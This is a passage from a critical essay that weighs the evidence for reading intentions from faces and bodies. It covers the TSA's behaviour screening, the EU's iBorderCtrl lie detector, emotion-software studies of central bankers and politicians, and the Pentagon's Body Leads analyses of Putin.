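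By then the department had cut the number of officer posts from 3,131 to 2,660, saving about $35.4 million a year, according to another GAO report titled *Aviation Security* (September 2017). The TSA had also begun covert tests of whether officers noticed certain signs, but it had no plans for more after a first phase at four airports. When it modelled the value of different security measures, it had to rely on expert opinion for the officers because it had no data on their performance.

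The TSA ended SPOT's successor as a separate programme in November 2017 and moved the officers into ordinary screening. It did so partly because of the auditors' criticism, but also because a 2016 law required it to use these officers at checkpoints and it needed more staff there as passenger numbers grew. Some screeners continued to use the method. In January 2019, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), 2,541 of about 43,000 screeners had training in the revised signs, and they used them mostly alongside dogs that sniff for explosives. The Skeptic wrongly implied in December 2026 that the whole programme was still running under a new name. It is unclear whether some screeners still use the 36 signs.

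### From officers to sensors

While SPOT was still growing, the department tried to replace officers' observations with instruments. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology project used cameras and other remote sensors to measure signs such as heart rate, breathing, skin temperature and eye movements, and looked for a pattern that would reveal what the department called "malintent". The department does not appear to have published a field test showing that it found one. Sensors can measure a pulse more accurately than an officer can guess it, but JASON's objection still applies because the measurement does not explain why the heart is beating fast.

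Researchers at the University of Arizona developed AVATAR, a kiosk with an animated interviewer on a screen. According to FIS International, a company that writes about lie detection, the traveller answers the kiosk's questions while sensors covertly record facial expressions, eye movements, the voice and other responses. A kiosk asks everyone the same questions in the same tone, so it avoids the problem of interviewers whose fidgeting makes suspects fidget. Its makers can train it on volunteers instructed to lie, but those lies are still part of a laboratory experiment.

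### iBorderCtrl

The European Union's iBorderCtrl project ran from 2016 to 2019 with a grant of about €4.5 million. AlgorithmWatch says it combined identity checks, document authentication and risk assessment with lie detection. The lie detection would come first, with the traveller using a webcam before leaving home to answer questions from a computer-animated figure, according to Popular Science's *Here’s how an AI lie detector can tell when you’re fibbing*. The software would calculate how likely the traveller was to be lying, and a border guard could use the result to decide how closely to question them.

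The project built this part on Silent Talker, a patented system from Manchester Metropolitan University. It first locates the face and eyes in each frame of video. A set of small neural networks then records details such as whether an eye is half closed, where it is looking and how the head is moving. The program adds these up over periods of a few seconds. A final network, trained on interviews with people known to be lying or telling the truth, converts each set of totals into a score between truthful and deceptive.

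Silent Talker links movements directly to lying without naming an emotion, so its accuracy depends on whether that link holds for new people. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2020), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, criticise the project's notion of "biomarkers of deceit", and Minkin and Brandner, in *Borderline decisions?*, argue that the project's use of lie detection lacked justification.

The best-known accuracy figure, 75 per cent, comes from a test on 32 volunteers rather than on travellers with something to hide (The Intercept, 2019). If the system was right about 24 of the 32, its true accuracy on similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 87 per cent. The researchers acknowledged that they had fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arabic participants than white Europeans, which is a serious gap for a system meant to screen people entering Europe. Lie-detection programs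 tested on unfamiliar datasets have usually scored well below 75 per cent.

The project held pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. These could show whether the equipment worked at a border post and how guards used it, but they could not easily measure accuracy because nobody knew independently which travellers were lying. A reporter from The Intercept tried the system at the Hungarian border with Serbia and answered honestly, but the software classified 4 of her 16 answers as false. One person's test is little evidence of the overall error rate.

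Outsiders found it hard to learn more. Researchers who requested the project's papers received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who later sat in the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency in 2019 for documents that included the project's ethical and legal assessments. The EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour in December 2021, but let the agency withhold much of the material to protect the commercial interests of the project's partners. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. Neither court ruled on whether the lie detector worked. Commercial secrecy need not have prevented a better test, because an independent laboratory can try a system on new people without seeing its code.

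### Border technology in 2025 and 2026

The border systems that agencies are now expanding check who travellers are, not what they intend. *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all* (Burt, 2026) reports that American border authorities and British airports, among others, are extending face recognition. By early 2027, Britain plans to let some travellers through contactless gates without a passport scan, according to Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK’s new contactless e-gates* (2026). Such a gate compares a face with a stored photograph, and its operators can count its mistakes because the traveller either is or is not the person in the picture.

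Neither report describes a trial of software that reads intentions. This is only weak evidence that no such trial is under way, since the TSA kept its list of signs secret and the iBorderCtrl partners fought to keep their documents from the public. EU law does not rule out such a trial, because it treats lie detectors at borders as high-risk systems rather than banning them.

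## Statistical studies of leaders on video

Central-bank governors may be the best leaders for testing forecasts based on facial expressions. A governor often gives a press conference after each policy meeting, in much the same setting every time, so researchers can compare his face with dozens of similar recordings. They can also check their forecasts against the bank's policy decision at the next meeting. Airport officers had no such baseline for the strangers they watched and seldom found out what those people intended. Investors also trade during the press conference, so researchers can compare the governor's expressions with share prices minute by minute.

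Central bank governors are imperfect subjects because most have only one vote on a board, so a governor who is sure that interest rates must rise may still be outvoted. But a method that fails on governors is unlikely to work on a president, who appears irregularly and can decide on any day.

### Kuroda's "anger" and "disgust"

In 2017 Yoshiyuki Suimon of Nomura Securities and Daichi Isami of Microsoft, working in their own time, analysed the facial expressions of Haruhiko Kuroda, then governor of the Bank of Japan. Reuters reported that they took a screenshot every half-second from video of his press conferences and ran the images through Microsoft's Emotion API. The program scored each face for seven emotions and a neutral expression, the same eight labels that OpenFace uses.

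Bank of Japan governor Haruhiko Kuroda looked neutral most of the time. But Suimon and Isami (2017), in *BOJ monetary policy analysis based on the facial expression analysis*, found that his "anger" and "disgust" scores rose a lot six or seven weeks before each of two major policy changes in 2016, and that "sadness" tended to fall afterwards. In January the bank introduced negative interest rates, which charge commercial banks for some of the money they keep with it. In September it adopted yield curve control, under which it steers long-term interest rates as well as short-term ones. Suimon and Isami concluded that Kuroda had begun to sense the limits of his existing policies. Suimon said that institutional investors had already contacted him about the research.

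Their explanation is plausible, since a governor who has started to doubt his policy may well be irritable when he has to defend it. But journalists also ask harder questions when a policy is failing, and a failing policy is more likely to change. Kuroda could have frowned at the questions without any plan to act, and his frowns would still have come before the changes. Comparing his face during hostile questions at many other meetings would help distinguish between the two explanations.

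It also matters how often the scores rose when no change followed. Suppose "anger" was high at 4 of 20 press conferences, including the two before the policy changes. An investor who bet on a change whenever the score was high would have been right twice in four attempts, much better than the base rate of 2 in 20. If the score was high at 10 of the 20, the investor would have been right only twice in ten attempts.

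### Two events and eight scores

With only two policy changes and many scores from the program, a score could appear to predict both changes by chance. Suppose that a score has nothing to do with policy and is high at one press conference in five by chance. The probability that it is high before both changes is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, or 4 per cent. With eight such independent scores, the probability that at least one is high before both changes is 1 − (24/25)⁸, or about 28 per cent.

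An unusually low score could also look like a signal. If each score is low at another fifth of press conferences, it has a 2/25 chance of being high both times or low both times. The chance that at least one of the eight scores follows one of these patterns is 1 − (23/25)⁸, or 49 per cent.

These figures don't give the probability that the Kuroda result was luck. The eight scores are not independent, because they add up to 100 per cent and a rise in one must lower others. Suimon and Isami also found that two scores rose together, which would be less likely to happen by chance than a rise in one if the two were unrelated. But angry and disgusted faces can both have lowered brows, so the program may have raised both scores in response to the same frown. The researchers also had to choose what counted as a major change and how large a rise had to be to count, and each choice added another way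 to get a positive result by chance.

An out-of-sample test would address most of these problems. The researchers would fix the rule in advance and apply it to press conferences they had not used to find it. Kuroda stayed in office until April 2023, so they could test the 2017 rule on more than five years of later footage. The abstracts of this study and its sequel do not mention such a test. Other researchers would now struggle to repeat the original analysis, because Microsoft began withdrawing its emotion scores in 2022.

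### A different pattern for Draghi

Suimon and Isami (2018), in *ECB monetary policy analysis based on the facial expression analysis*, then applied the same program to Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB) at the time. They reported that his "happiness" fell and his "sadness" rose just before major changes. They did not mention the anger and disgust they had found in Kuroda. Uetake (2018), in *Japanese researchers seek to unmask Draghi's poker face to predict policy changes*, reported for Reuters that the study ran from June 2016 to December 2017 and again had two events, both steps towards buying fewer bonds.

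This doesn't refute the Kuroda study, because one governor may scowl where another looks glum. But if each leader has his own signs, an analyst has to learn them from that leader's decisions, and there were only two decisions each for Kuroda and Draghi. Under the assumptions that gave 49 per cent for one governor, both men would show some consistent pattern about one time in four even if the scores were meaningless.

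Suimon and Isami also measured the ECB's vice-president, Vítor Constâncio, who sat beside Draghi. Constâncio's "happiness" score tended to move in the opposite direction to Draghi's whether or not a policy change was coming, and they suggested that this kept the overall impression neutral. Kiyoshi Izumi, a specialist in financial data at the University of Tokyo, told Uetake that studying officials together provided stronger samples. However, adding officials does not increase the number of policy decisions, and each extra face adds eight scores in which a pattern could appear by chance.

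Suimon came closest to a forecast in March 2018, when he said that Kuroda's recent press conferences showed no sign of an imminent major change. Even if he was right, that would be weak evidence for his method, because central banks make no major change at most of their meetings.

### How markets respond to a Fed chair's face

The research on American central bankers has far more data, but it mostly measures how investors respond to a face. Curti and Kazinnik's *Let's face it* (2023) found that markets reacted badly to negative expressions on the faces of chairs of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank. An earlier version (2021) describes the method. Curti and Kazinnik took a frame every two seconds from 46 press conferences that Ben Bernanke, Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell gave between 2011 and 2020, and scored the frames with Microsoft's software. They averaged the anger,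 disgust and fear scores over three minutes and divided the result by that chair's usual level, a simple personal baseline. They then measured how prices moved in the next three minutes, controlling for the chair's negative words, the interest-rate decision that day and several other influences.

When the negative score was one standard deviation higher, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by an extra 0.528 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), or about 53 cents on a $10,000 investment. The effect faded within five to ten minutes. It was stronger when the chair was talking about future policy, which suggests that investors interpreted the chair's face in light of the topic.

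The price of ten-year Treasury futures, which are contracts on American government bonds, showed no statistically significant response. This weakens the case for forecasting interest rates from the chair's face, because bond prices depend heavily on what investors expect the Fed to do. Curti and Kazinnik say that other studies have also found these futures less sensitive to the press conferences than other assets.

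The result for shares has weaknesses too. A hard question could both make the chair frown and lead to an answer that disappoints investors, and a count of negative words would only partly capture how disappointing the answer was. The working paper also calculates its margins of error by grouping the data by chair. That method needs many groups to be reliable, and there were only three chairs.

*More Than Words* (Alexopoulos, Han and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of delivery from that of words more cleanly. Twice a year the Fed chair testifies to one chamber of Congress and then, usually within a day or two, reads virtually the same remarks to the other. Investors already know the words the second time, so any reaction to the remarks is more likely to be a response to the voice and face. The study covered 32 testimonies by Bernanke and Yellen, with more than 9 million video frames.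 Share prices generally rose when the chair's expression became less negative, and they still reacted to voice and face on the second day. The pattern was clearer for Bernanke than for Yellen, whose expressed emotions often had no significant effect.

The effects in that study grew over the following days until they were comparable to those of an interest rate cut, whereas the effects Curti and Kazinnik found disappeared within minutes. Both findings could be right, since the events and methods differ, but such different results make it hard to say how much a chair's face affects markets.

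Alexopoulos and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the software. They ignored mouth and cheek movements, because speech produces them whatever the speaker feels. They report that standard tools gave different results because their makers had not trained them on people who are talking. They left happiness out of the face score for a similar reason, but also say that including it tended to make the results less significant and harder to explain. That is a poor reason to exclude it, because dropping a measure that weakens the results favours the hypothesis they were testing.

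Ng (2024), in *Strategic Control of Facial Expressions by the Fed Chair*, made deepfakes by using AI to put each chair's face on video of another, so that Powell's face, for instance, made Yellen's movements. DeepFace, a free emotion-recognition program, scored the same movements differently when the face changed. The largest difference was in "disgust" when Powell's face replaced Yellen's, while "sadness", "surprise" and "neutral" changed least.

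Ng takes this as support for the idea that investors read the same expression differently on different chairs. But he tested the software, not investors, and the face-swapping program may not have copied every movement exactly. The experiment is better evidence that raw emotion scores partly reflect the shape of a person's face. If so, a higher anger score for one leader doesn't show that he is angrier than another.

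His market results also support Curti and Kazinnik less than he suggests. Negative expressions went with larger price changes, but he found no meaningful link once he took into account whether prices rose or fell. Investors may have disagreed about what a frown meant, as he proposes, but the signal would be much less useful to a trader who could not tell from it which way prices would move.

### From market reactions to decisions

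None of these results shows that a chair's face predicts the Fed's next decision. If traders believe that a frown means the economy is in trouble, they will sell when the chair frowns, and prices will fall, even if he frowned because the lights were too bright. Researchers would correctly find that the market reacted to his face, and a quick trader might make money, but nobody would have learned anything about his plans.

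Alexopoulos and colleagues found that, during congressional testimonies, markets responded about as strongly to the emotions of members of Congress as to those of the chair. The members have no vote on interest rates and no inside knowledge of the next decision, so a market reaction to someone's emotions does not prove that the person has revealed a plan.

Researchers could use the existing recordings to test directly whether a chair's expressions help predict the Fed's next interest-rate decision. For each press conference, they could record the chair's expressions, the rate that investors already expected after the next meeting, and what the Fed then did. Curti and Kazinnik included the decision from the same meeting, which the Fed had announced before the press conference began. The expressions would be useful only if adding them made the investors' forecast of the next decision more accurate,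 an improvement called incremental validity.

More recent work has added data but still focuses on markets. *The Emotions of Monetary Policy*, by Barry, Bruns and four colleagues (2025), covers 100 press conferences by Draghi and his successor, Christine Lagarde, between 2012 and 2023, according to Central Banking's *ECB presidents' displays of emotion affect markets*. Its main result, according to Reuters' *ECB's Lagarde moves markets with a frown, Draghi with a smile* (2025), is that Draghi's statements moved markets more when he smiled, while Lagarde's hints at higher interest rates had a stronger effect on bond yields when she looked angry. *Emotion in euro area monetary policy communication and bond yields*, by Kanelis and Siklos (2025), found that the emotions in Draghi's voice and words affected bond yields, but it did not study his face.

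In the ECB research, both presidents were more likely to look angry the further inflation was from the bank's 2 per cent target. The bank is also more likely to raise rates when inflation is too high, so angry faces would tend to come before rate rises. An analyst could build an accurate forecast on this link, but the public inflation figures would probably have given the same forecast without any video.

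The scores may not reflect what a leader feels. Bullish Securities Triumvirate's *The Emotions of Monetary Policy* (2025), a newsletter summary of the study, reports that the software rated Draghi's face as 62 per cent "sad" on average during his opening statements, compared with 15 per cent for Lagarde. Draghi's resting face, or the way he looked down at his text, probably resembled what the program had learned to call sadness, since he is unlikely to have felt sad through most of his opening statements.

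Studies of company executives come a little closer to forecasting, because researchers can compare expressions with a firm's later results. Curti and Kazinnik summarise work by Akansu and colleagues in which firms became more profitable after their chief executives looked angry or disgusted in media interviews, and less profitable after they looked happy, the opposite of what an analyst relying on common sense would have guessed. The result suggests that expressions may carry some information about a firm's future, but it does not show that they reveal an executive's decisions or intentions, since profits can rise without the executive having planned it.

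### Leaders who control their expressions

Kuroda laughed when journalists asked him in October 2017 about the research on his face. According to Reuters, he objected that people will change their behaviour if those watching them base decisions on a specific indicator.

A governor who knows the rule could rehearse in front of similar software until his scores stay neutral. He could also signal deliberately with his face, as Bank of England governors reputedly did in the early twentieth century, when they could discipline a banker by raising an eyebrow. An ECB president who read that Draghi's smile had strengthened his message would have a reason to smile at the right moment.

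Some evidence suggests that leaders do not manage their faces very closely. Ng found that Fed chairs showed more negative expressions and fewer neutral ones as they gained experience. He reasons that a chair who wanted calm markets would have learned to show fewer negative expressions, and concludes that the chairs were not controlling their expressions strategically. But a chair may not know or care about price movements of a few cents, or may want to look stern about inflation. Ng acknowledges that he could not test the chairs' intentions directly.

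Draghi's scores changed less than Kuroda's, and Suimon told Uetake that this suggested greater control, "whether he is doing so consciously or not". The software might also respond less to Draghi's face. Testing this would require comparing Draghi's scores across settings, such as in public and in private, but private footage of a central banker is hard to get.

Deliberate control also makes failed forecasts hard to interpret. If Kuroda's "anger" had stopped predicting policy after October 2017, sceptics could say the pattern had always been luck, and supporters could say he had learned to hide his anger. An intelligence agency might avoid this problem by keeping its method secret, but then outsiders could not check it. Researchers could instead use old footage of governors who had no reason to expect software to examine their faces. They could look for a rule in half of the recordings and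 test it on the rest.

### Automated coding of politicians

A politician's decisions are harder to score, and most software studies of politicians don't try. *The Face of Populism* (Major and Tomašević, 2024) compared 44 political leaders from 15 countries, using five videos of each. A free program scored about 300 frames per video for six emotions and a neutral expression. Leaders whose parties used more populist rhetoric, according to a survey of experts, showed more negative expressions on average and looked neutral less often.

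To check the program, five people labelled 514 of the frames as positive, negative or neutral. The software agreed with the majority label 53 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing. Averaging over hundreds of frames would largely cancel out random errors, but not systematic ones. For example, if the program misclassified loud speech as anger and populists shouted more, it would rate them as angrier whatever they felt.

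The videos came from the official channels of the leaders or their parties, and included advertisements and promotional films. Major and Tomašević chose them to study how leaders present themselves, so it did not matter whether the anger was real. An analyst trying to learn what a prime minister plans can infer almost nothing from staged anger in a campaign film.

Joo, Bucy and Seidel (2019), in *Automated Coding of Televised Leader Displays*, trained a program on one debate, the first between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016. A student had divided the debate into 533 ten-second segments and noted each candidate's expressions and gestures in every segment. The program learned to reproduce these notes from OpenFace's face measurements and a similar tool's body positions. Its average score was 0.825 for Trump and 0.858 for Clinton, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.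 It scored highest on how active a candidate was and whether they were looking at their opponent.

These scores are probably higher than they would be for another debate, because the training and test segments came from the same debate. Joo and colleagues also tried a program trained on 91,793 pictures of other people's faces. The table compares the two.

| Expression | Trump: trained on the debate | Trump: trained on other faces | Clinton: trained on the debate | Clinton: trained on other faces |
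|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Happy | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The general program did much worse than the specialised one on Trump, but as well or better on Clinton's angry and happy faces. When Trump was speaking, it sometimes mistook his open mouth for a smile. This is good evidence that a program may need training on a particular leader even to describe that leader's expressions correctly.

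The student's categories paired each emotion with a social signal, such as "anger/threat" and "happiness/reassurance". "Threat" describes how the display looks to others, not whether the person plans to act. The program scored Trump highest for happiness and reassurance when Clinton attacked him, for instance when she said he had publicly invited Putin to hack Americans, an accusation he was laughing off. An analyst who saw only the label could think he was trying to reassure her.

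### A model of Trump's "emotional rhythms"

Meng (2025), in *Multimodal AI-based visualization of strategic leaders' emotional dynamics*, studied Trump's announcement of a 125 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and makes the much bolder claim that such decisions come at a particular point in a cycle of tension, anger and control. Meng suggests that governments could watch for this point and time their diplomacy to it, for example by offering Trump a way to back down "the moment he closes his eyes".

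The paper interprets five images of Trump's face one by one. It reads a furrowed brow and a direct gaze as "fierce advocacy", and closed eyes as a sign of anxiety or mental strain. It then rates his tension at 4.5 out of 5 and his anger at 4, and its detailed charts make the model seem more precise than five images can justify. The images come from interviews after the tariff announcement, so they could not have been used to predict it. Because the paper covers only one event, it also cannot show how often Trump has these expressions when no tariff follows, or how often he imposes a tariff without them.

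*A Personal Model of Trumpery* (Van der Zee, Poppe and colleagues, 2022) is a better example of how to study one leader. It analysed the words in Trump's tweets, using tweets whose accuracy journalists had checked. A model based on the kinds of words he chose separated true tweets from false ones with 73 per cent accuracy on the 469 tweets used to fit it, and 74 per cent on a separate set of 484. It was also about five percentage points more accurate than general models of deceptive language, which supports the case for studying leaders individually.

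Unlike the Kuroda study, this study had hundreds of scored cases from one person and a test on new ones. But it scored tweets by whether fact-checkers found them false, which does not establish that Trump knew they were false, let alone what he intended to do. Van der Zee and colleagues argue that the false tweets were not random mistakes because their wording differed from that of the true ones, though the two groups may also have differed in subject. Even if Beijing knew for certain that a claim about trade was false, it still would not know whether a tariff was coming.

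### From central banks to world leaders

Suimon planned to study other central bankers, and Izumi thought researchers could collect data on important people around the world to predict what would happen next. *Algorithmic Foreign Policy*, an opinion post on Scientific American's former blog network, extended the idea to diplomacy. It described hypothetical software watching the June 2019 summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, attended by the leaders of China, Russia, India and other Asian states. After a meeting between India and China, the software might predict new trade deals within six months, and after one between Russia and Iran, rising tensions within two months.

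In their Bank of Japan research, Suimon and Isami found expressions that came before changes they already knew about, but the post treats this as a working system that can predict what the governor will do. The proposal would also lose most of what makes central banks a good test. Summits have no fixed date by which a leader must decide, and two analysts could easily disagree about whether tensions had risen. A trade deal is easier to recognise, but officials may have settled its terms before the leaders met. A smile at the summit would then reveal nothing the negotiators didn't already know.

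More patterns would also appear by chance. Eight leaders form 28 pairs, and if software gives each person eight emotion scores, there are 16 scores to examine in every pair, or 448 in total. If each pair later has two notable events, and each score is high at one meeting in five for reasons unrelated to either event, about 18 of the 448 scores would be high before both events by chance, and each could be mistaken for a real finding.

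The United Nations Security Council would be a more practical place to try the idea. Its members often speak on camera in the same room before they vote, and the votes are public. Researchers could test whether an ambassador's face improves a forecast based on the speeches, the draft resolution and the country's past votes. But ambassadors usually vote on instructions from their governments, so even a good result would not show that the method works on the leaders who give those instructions.

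## The Pentagon's studies of Vladimir Putin's movements

For almost two decades, the American military paid for research into how foreign leaders move. Its best-known project, Body Leads, tried to infer from film how Vladimir Putin and other leaders make decisions. The Body Leads work that has become public is mostly character sketches and advice, with little that can be checked for accuracy, whereas the studies of central bankers compared faces with recorded policy changes.

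Brenda Connors, a former State Department officer and a research fellow at the Naval War College in Rhode Island, directed Body Leads. The Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon think tank that studies military trends 20 to 30 years ahead, funded it. USA Today (2014) revealed the project as Russia was seizing Crimea and reported, citing government records, that the office had backed Connors's work since 1996. John Kirby, then the Pentagon's press secretary, said the project began at the State Department and moved to the Defense Department in 2003, according to *Pentagon Monitors Body Language of World Leaders*. Both accounts can be true if the office supported Connors's research before it took over the project.

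Reports of the project's cost differ. USA Today counted about $300,000 in payments to outside experts since 2009. By early 2015 that total was at least $365,000, according to a later USA Today report carried by the television station WHAS11. Most of it apparently went to Richard Rende, a psychiatrist at Brown University (more than $230,000), and Timothy Colton, a Harvard expert on Russia ($113,915). Kirby, however, said the project had cost about $300,000 *a year* since 2009, or roughly $1.5 million by 2014. His figure may include salaries and other internal costs, or he may have mistaken the newspaper's total for an annual sum.

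Kirby also said, according to Business Insider's *The Pentagon Has A Team Studying The Body Language Of World Leaders*, that nobody had used the studies to inform any policy or programme decision at the Defense Department. The defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, learned of them from the newspaper. An official at the Office of Net Assessment was less definite, telling USA Today that the office makes no policy recommendations and so could not be certain how policymakers had used the research.

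Connors still gave advice in a 2011 report on Putin and Dmitry Medvedev, who was president from 2008 to 2012. She suggested that American officials give "the information-craving" Putin substantial policy papers and not expect him to debate a course of action in public. She called Medvedev an "Action Man" and recommended giving him priorities with a timetable. Such advice carries little risk, because a good briefing paper does no harm even if the theory behind it is wrong. Soviet officials received similar advice. In The Moscow Times' *How the U.S. Struggles to Crack the Putin Code*, the political consultant Yekaterina Egorova recalls advising the Soviet foreign minister to stand slightly behind James Baker, the American secretary of state, in photographs, to satisfy Baker's wish to lead.

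The Putin research later became an argument for closing the office. Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2025) complained in a letter to the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the research had nothing to do with comparing military strength, the office's main job. Five weeks later, on 13 March 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to close. His memo reassigned the staff, ended the office's contracts and asked for a plan to rebuild it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). That October he restored it at a lower rank and with a smaller budget, although an August 2026 list of officials by the Department of Defense (2026) records only the closure. It is unclear whether Body Leads was still running in 2025 or had ended years earlier. Neither the complaint nor the closure is evidence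 about whether Body Leads' method works.

### How movement pattern analysis works

Connors used movement pattern analysis, which began with the work of Rudolf Laban, a Hungarian dance instructor. During the Second World War, Laban studied how workers moved in British factories, where women had taken over the jobs of men who had gone to fight. His protégé Warren Lamb, a management consultant, adapted the method for companies, which have used it for about 50 years to choose executives and build management teams.

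*Predicting individual differences in decision-making process from signature movement styles* (Connors, Rende and Colton, 2013) explains the procedure. An analyst interviews someone for two hours about their life, career and present situation, and looks for moments when a gesture, which involves only part of the body, merges with a posture, which involves all of it. If a man jabs a finger, for example, the analyst records a merger only if his shoulders, back and legs join in the same forward push. Connors and colleagues think that mergers reveal a person's real motivation, and cite earlier research in which mergers accompanied sincere and relaxed speech.

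The analyst then sorts each merger into one of six categories. Three belong to "Assertion", in which a person uses pressure, pace and focus to get a result, and three to "Perspective", in which the person shapes and positions the body to take in the situation. Each pair of categories corresponds to a stage of making a decision.

| Stage | Assertion | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to information | Investigating: probing and classifying it | Exploring: taking in a broad range of ideas |
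| Forming an intention | Determining: applying pressure to stay resolved | Evaluating: weighing what matters most |
| Committing to action | Timing: choosing the right moment | Anticipating: foreseeing how the plan will unfold |

Finally, the analyst subtracts the percentage of Assertion mergers from the percentage of Perspective mergers. Someone with 60 Perspective mergers (40%) and 90 Assertion mergers (60%), for example, has a score of 40 − 60 = −20. A low score is supposed to mean that the person decides quickly on limited information, and a high score that they look around for longer first. Connors's team could not interview Putin for two hours, so they worked from film.

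Trained people, rather than AI, find and sort the movements by eye. Some of the press misunderstood this in 2014, including Watching America's *Now, US Studies Putin's Body Language*, which credited "highly sophisticated software" with detecting suspicious departures from a norm. To produce these scores, a program would have to learn the categories from human coders, and it would learn their mistakes too.

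### The test on twelve officers

The 2013 paper also reports a test of the method on 12 current or retired American military officers, each with 20 to 30 years of service. In a laboratory three months after their interviews, the officers made four hypothetical decisions about finance, health, voting and strategy. At each point an officer could decide or ask for one more piece of information. Across the four tasks, they made between 10 and 21 requests and took between 6 and 16 minutes.

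Officers who leaned towards Perspective asked for more information and took longer to respond, as the theory predicts. Their balance score had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of requests and 0.61 with response time. These estimates are very rough because only 12 officers took part. The approximate 95 per cent interval is −0.10 to 0.83 for requests and 0.06 to 0.88 for response time, so the link with requests could be strong or absent. Estimating that correlation to within 0.1 would take about 200 officers. The result for requests was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a link only in the predicted direction. The two findings also overlap, because officers who requested more information tended to take longer.

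The study was more careful than much of the work on body language. Connors and colleagues coded the movements before the officers did the tasks, and recorded the outcomes electronically so that nobody's opinion of an officer could affect the results. They used experienced decision-makers instead of students, and said larger studies would have to repeat the result. Two coders independently scored four of the 12 interviews and agreed 94 per cent of the time on whether a merger was Assertion or Perspective. By 2013, the TSA had not done this basic check of whether its airport officers agreed with each other.

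Connors, Rende and Colton (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability for movement pattern analysis (MPA)*, extended the double coding to all 12 interviews. Agreement on the balance score was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.41 on the raw number of how many more Perspective than Assertion mergers an officer made. One coder may have recorded more movements of every kind, which would not change the percentages. Or the coders may have formed a similar general impression of each officer and sorted doubtful movements to fit it.

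They could have got that impression from the officers' words. An officer who describes a career full of snap decisions will sound assertive however he moves. To separate the effect of words from that of movement, some coders could watch the interviews with the sound off while others read only the transcripts. If the transcripts predicted the officers' behaviour just as well, there would be little reason to study their movements.

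The 2014 paper is not a replication, because it uses the same officers and the same four tasks. In *Beyond Self-Report*, Connors, Rende and Colton (2016) describe the method's measures as "highly predictive" of how people approach decisions, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from these 12 people.

### From decision style to war

Even a perfect measure of decision style would not predict a war. Connors and colleagues deliberately analysed how the officers reached their decisions rather than what they decided. A president who asks for 20 briefings may order an invasion that one who asks for 10 might reject.

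Analysts also cannot use a stable movement style to predict when a leader will act. Lamb thought that each person's movement pattern was as distinctive as their DNA. If Putin's balance score was the same in 2013 and 2014, it cannot explain why he seized Crimea in 2014 and not the year before. At most, an analyst might use the score to estimate how long he would deliberate once the question came up.

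The officers' situation also differed greatly from a president's. They decided alone, with no ministers or allies to persuade and nothing at stake. In their 2016 review, Connors and colleagues respond to doubts about hypothetical tasks by citing research that associated scores on another decision test with real-life outcomes. This is a fair reason to take laboratory tasks seriously, but it concerns a different test and not decisions about war. The officers' test also did not show that coders get the same scores from a two-hour conversation as from film of state ceremonies, where protocol dictates much of how a leader moves.

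Some readings of Putin are also too vague to check. In 2004 Connors took his body language as a sign that he was "risk averse", according to a news report carried by NDTV. Putin annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many people would say this proved the reading wrong, but a defender could reply that he feared losing Ukraine more than a war. The reading would have fitted equally well if he had left Ukraine alone.

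### The 2008 report

Connors's team first noticed Putin's movements in television footage from 1 January 2000, the day after he became acting president. In a 2008 report for the Office of Net Assessment, Connors wrote that the movements revealed "a neurological abnormality". She thought a brain injury in infancy or before birth had affected the right side of his body, his facial expressions, his gaze and his hearing.

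The report also said that Putin had not crawled as a baby and that he had Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, which affected all his decisions. He supposedly compensated with "extreme control" over his own body and in how he governed. An analyst who accepts this has to infer an injury from a movement, a developmental condition from the injury and other behaviour, and a style of government from the condition, before asking what Putin plans to do.

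Connors acknowledged that the team could not prove the theory without scanning Putin's brain. Her description of the injury is also confused, because it refers to the "left temporal lobe of the prefrontal cortex", and the prefrontal cortex is part of the frontal lobe, not the temporal lobe. The later study of 12 officers cannot support the diagnosis, because it tested whether movements go with requests for information, not whether they reveal brain injuries or autism.

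The report named Stephen Porges, a psychiatry professor, as an expert who had concluded that Putin had Asperger's. After the report became public in 2015, Porges told The Moscow Times that he had examined footage of Putin. He denied having suggested the diagnosis and said he would not conclude that Putin had any form of autism. He pointed out that many people are uncomfortable in formal settings, including most of his academic colleagues and many people with a history of trauma.

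Looking uneasy is not specific to autism. Suppose that 1 person in 100 is autistic, that every autistic person looks uneasy at formal events, and that 10 per cent of everyone else does too. Only about one uneasy person in 11 would be autistic. These figures are invented, and assuming that every autistic person looks uneasy favours the theory, since many would not.

### The gunslinger's gait

In *Gunslinger's gait*, published in the medical journal BMJ, four neurologists (Araújo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2015) proposed a quite different explanation for one of Putin's movements. They studied YouTube videos in which his right arm hardly swings as he walks. They first thought of Parkinson's disease, because a reduced swing on one side can be its earliest visible sign. Old footage of the English footballer Ray Kennedy shows this sign while he was still playing at the top level, before anyone knew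 he had the disease.

But they decided Parkinson's was unlikely. Putin had no visible tremor, his handwriting was quick and did not shrink, and he could swim, lift weights and practise judo. His walk had also stayed the same for years, and Parkinson's would probably have caused other symptoms in that time. They could not check for early signs that don't show on film, such as disturbed sleep.

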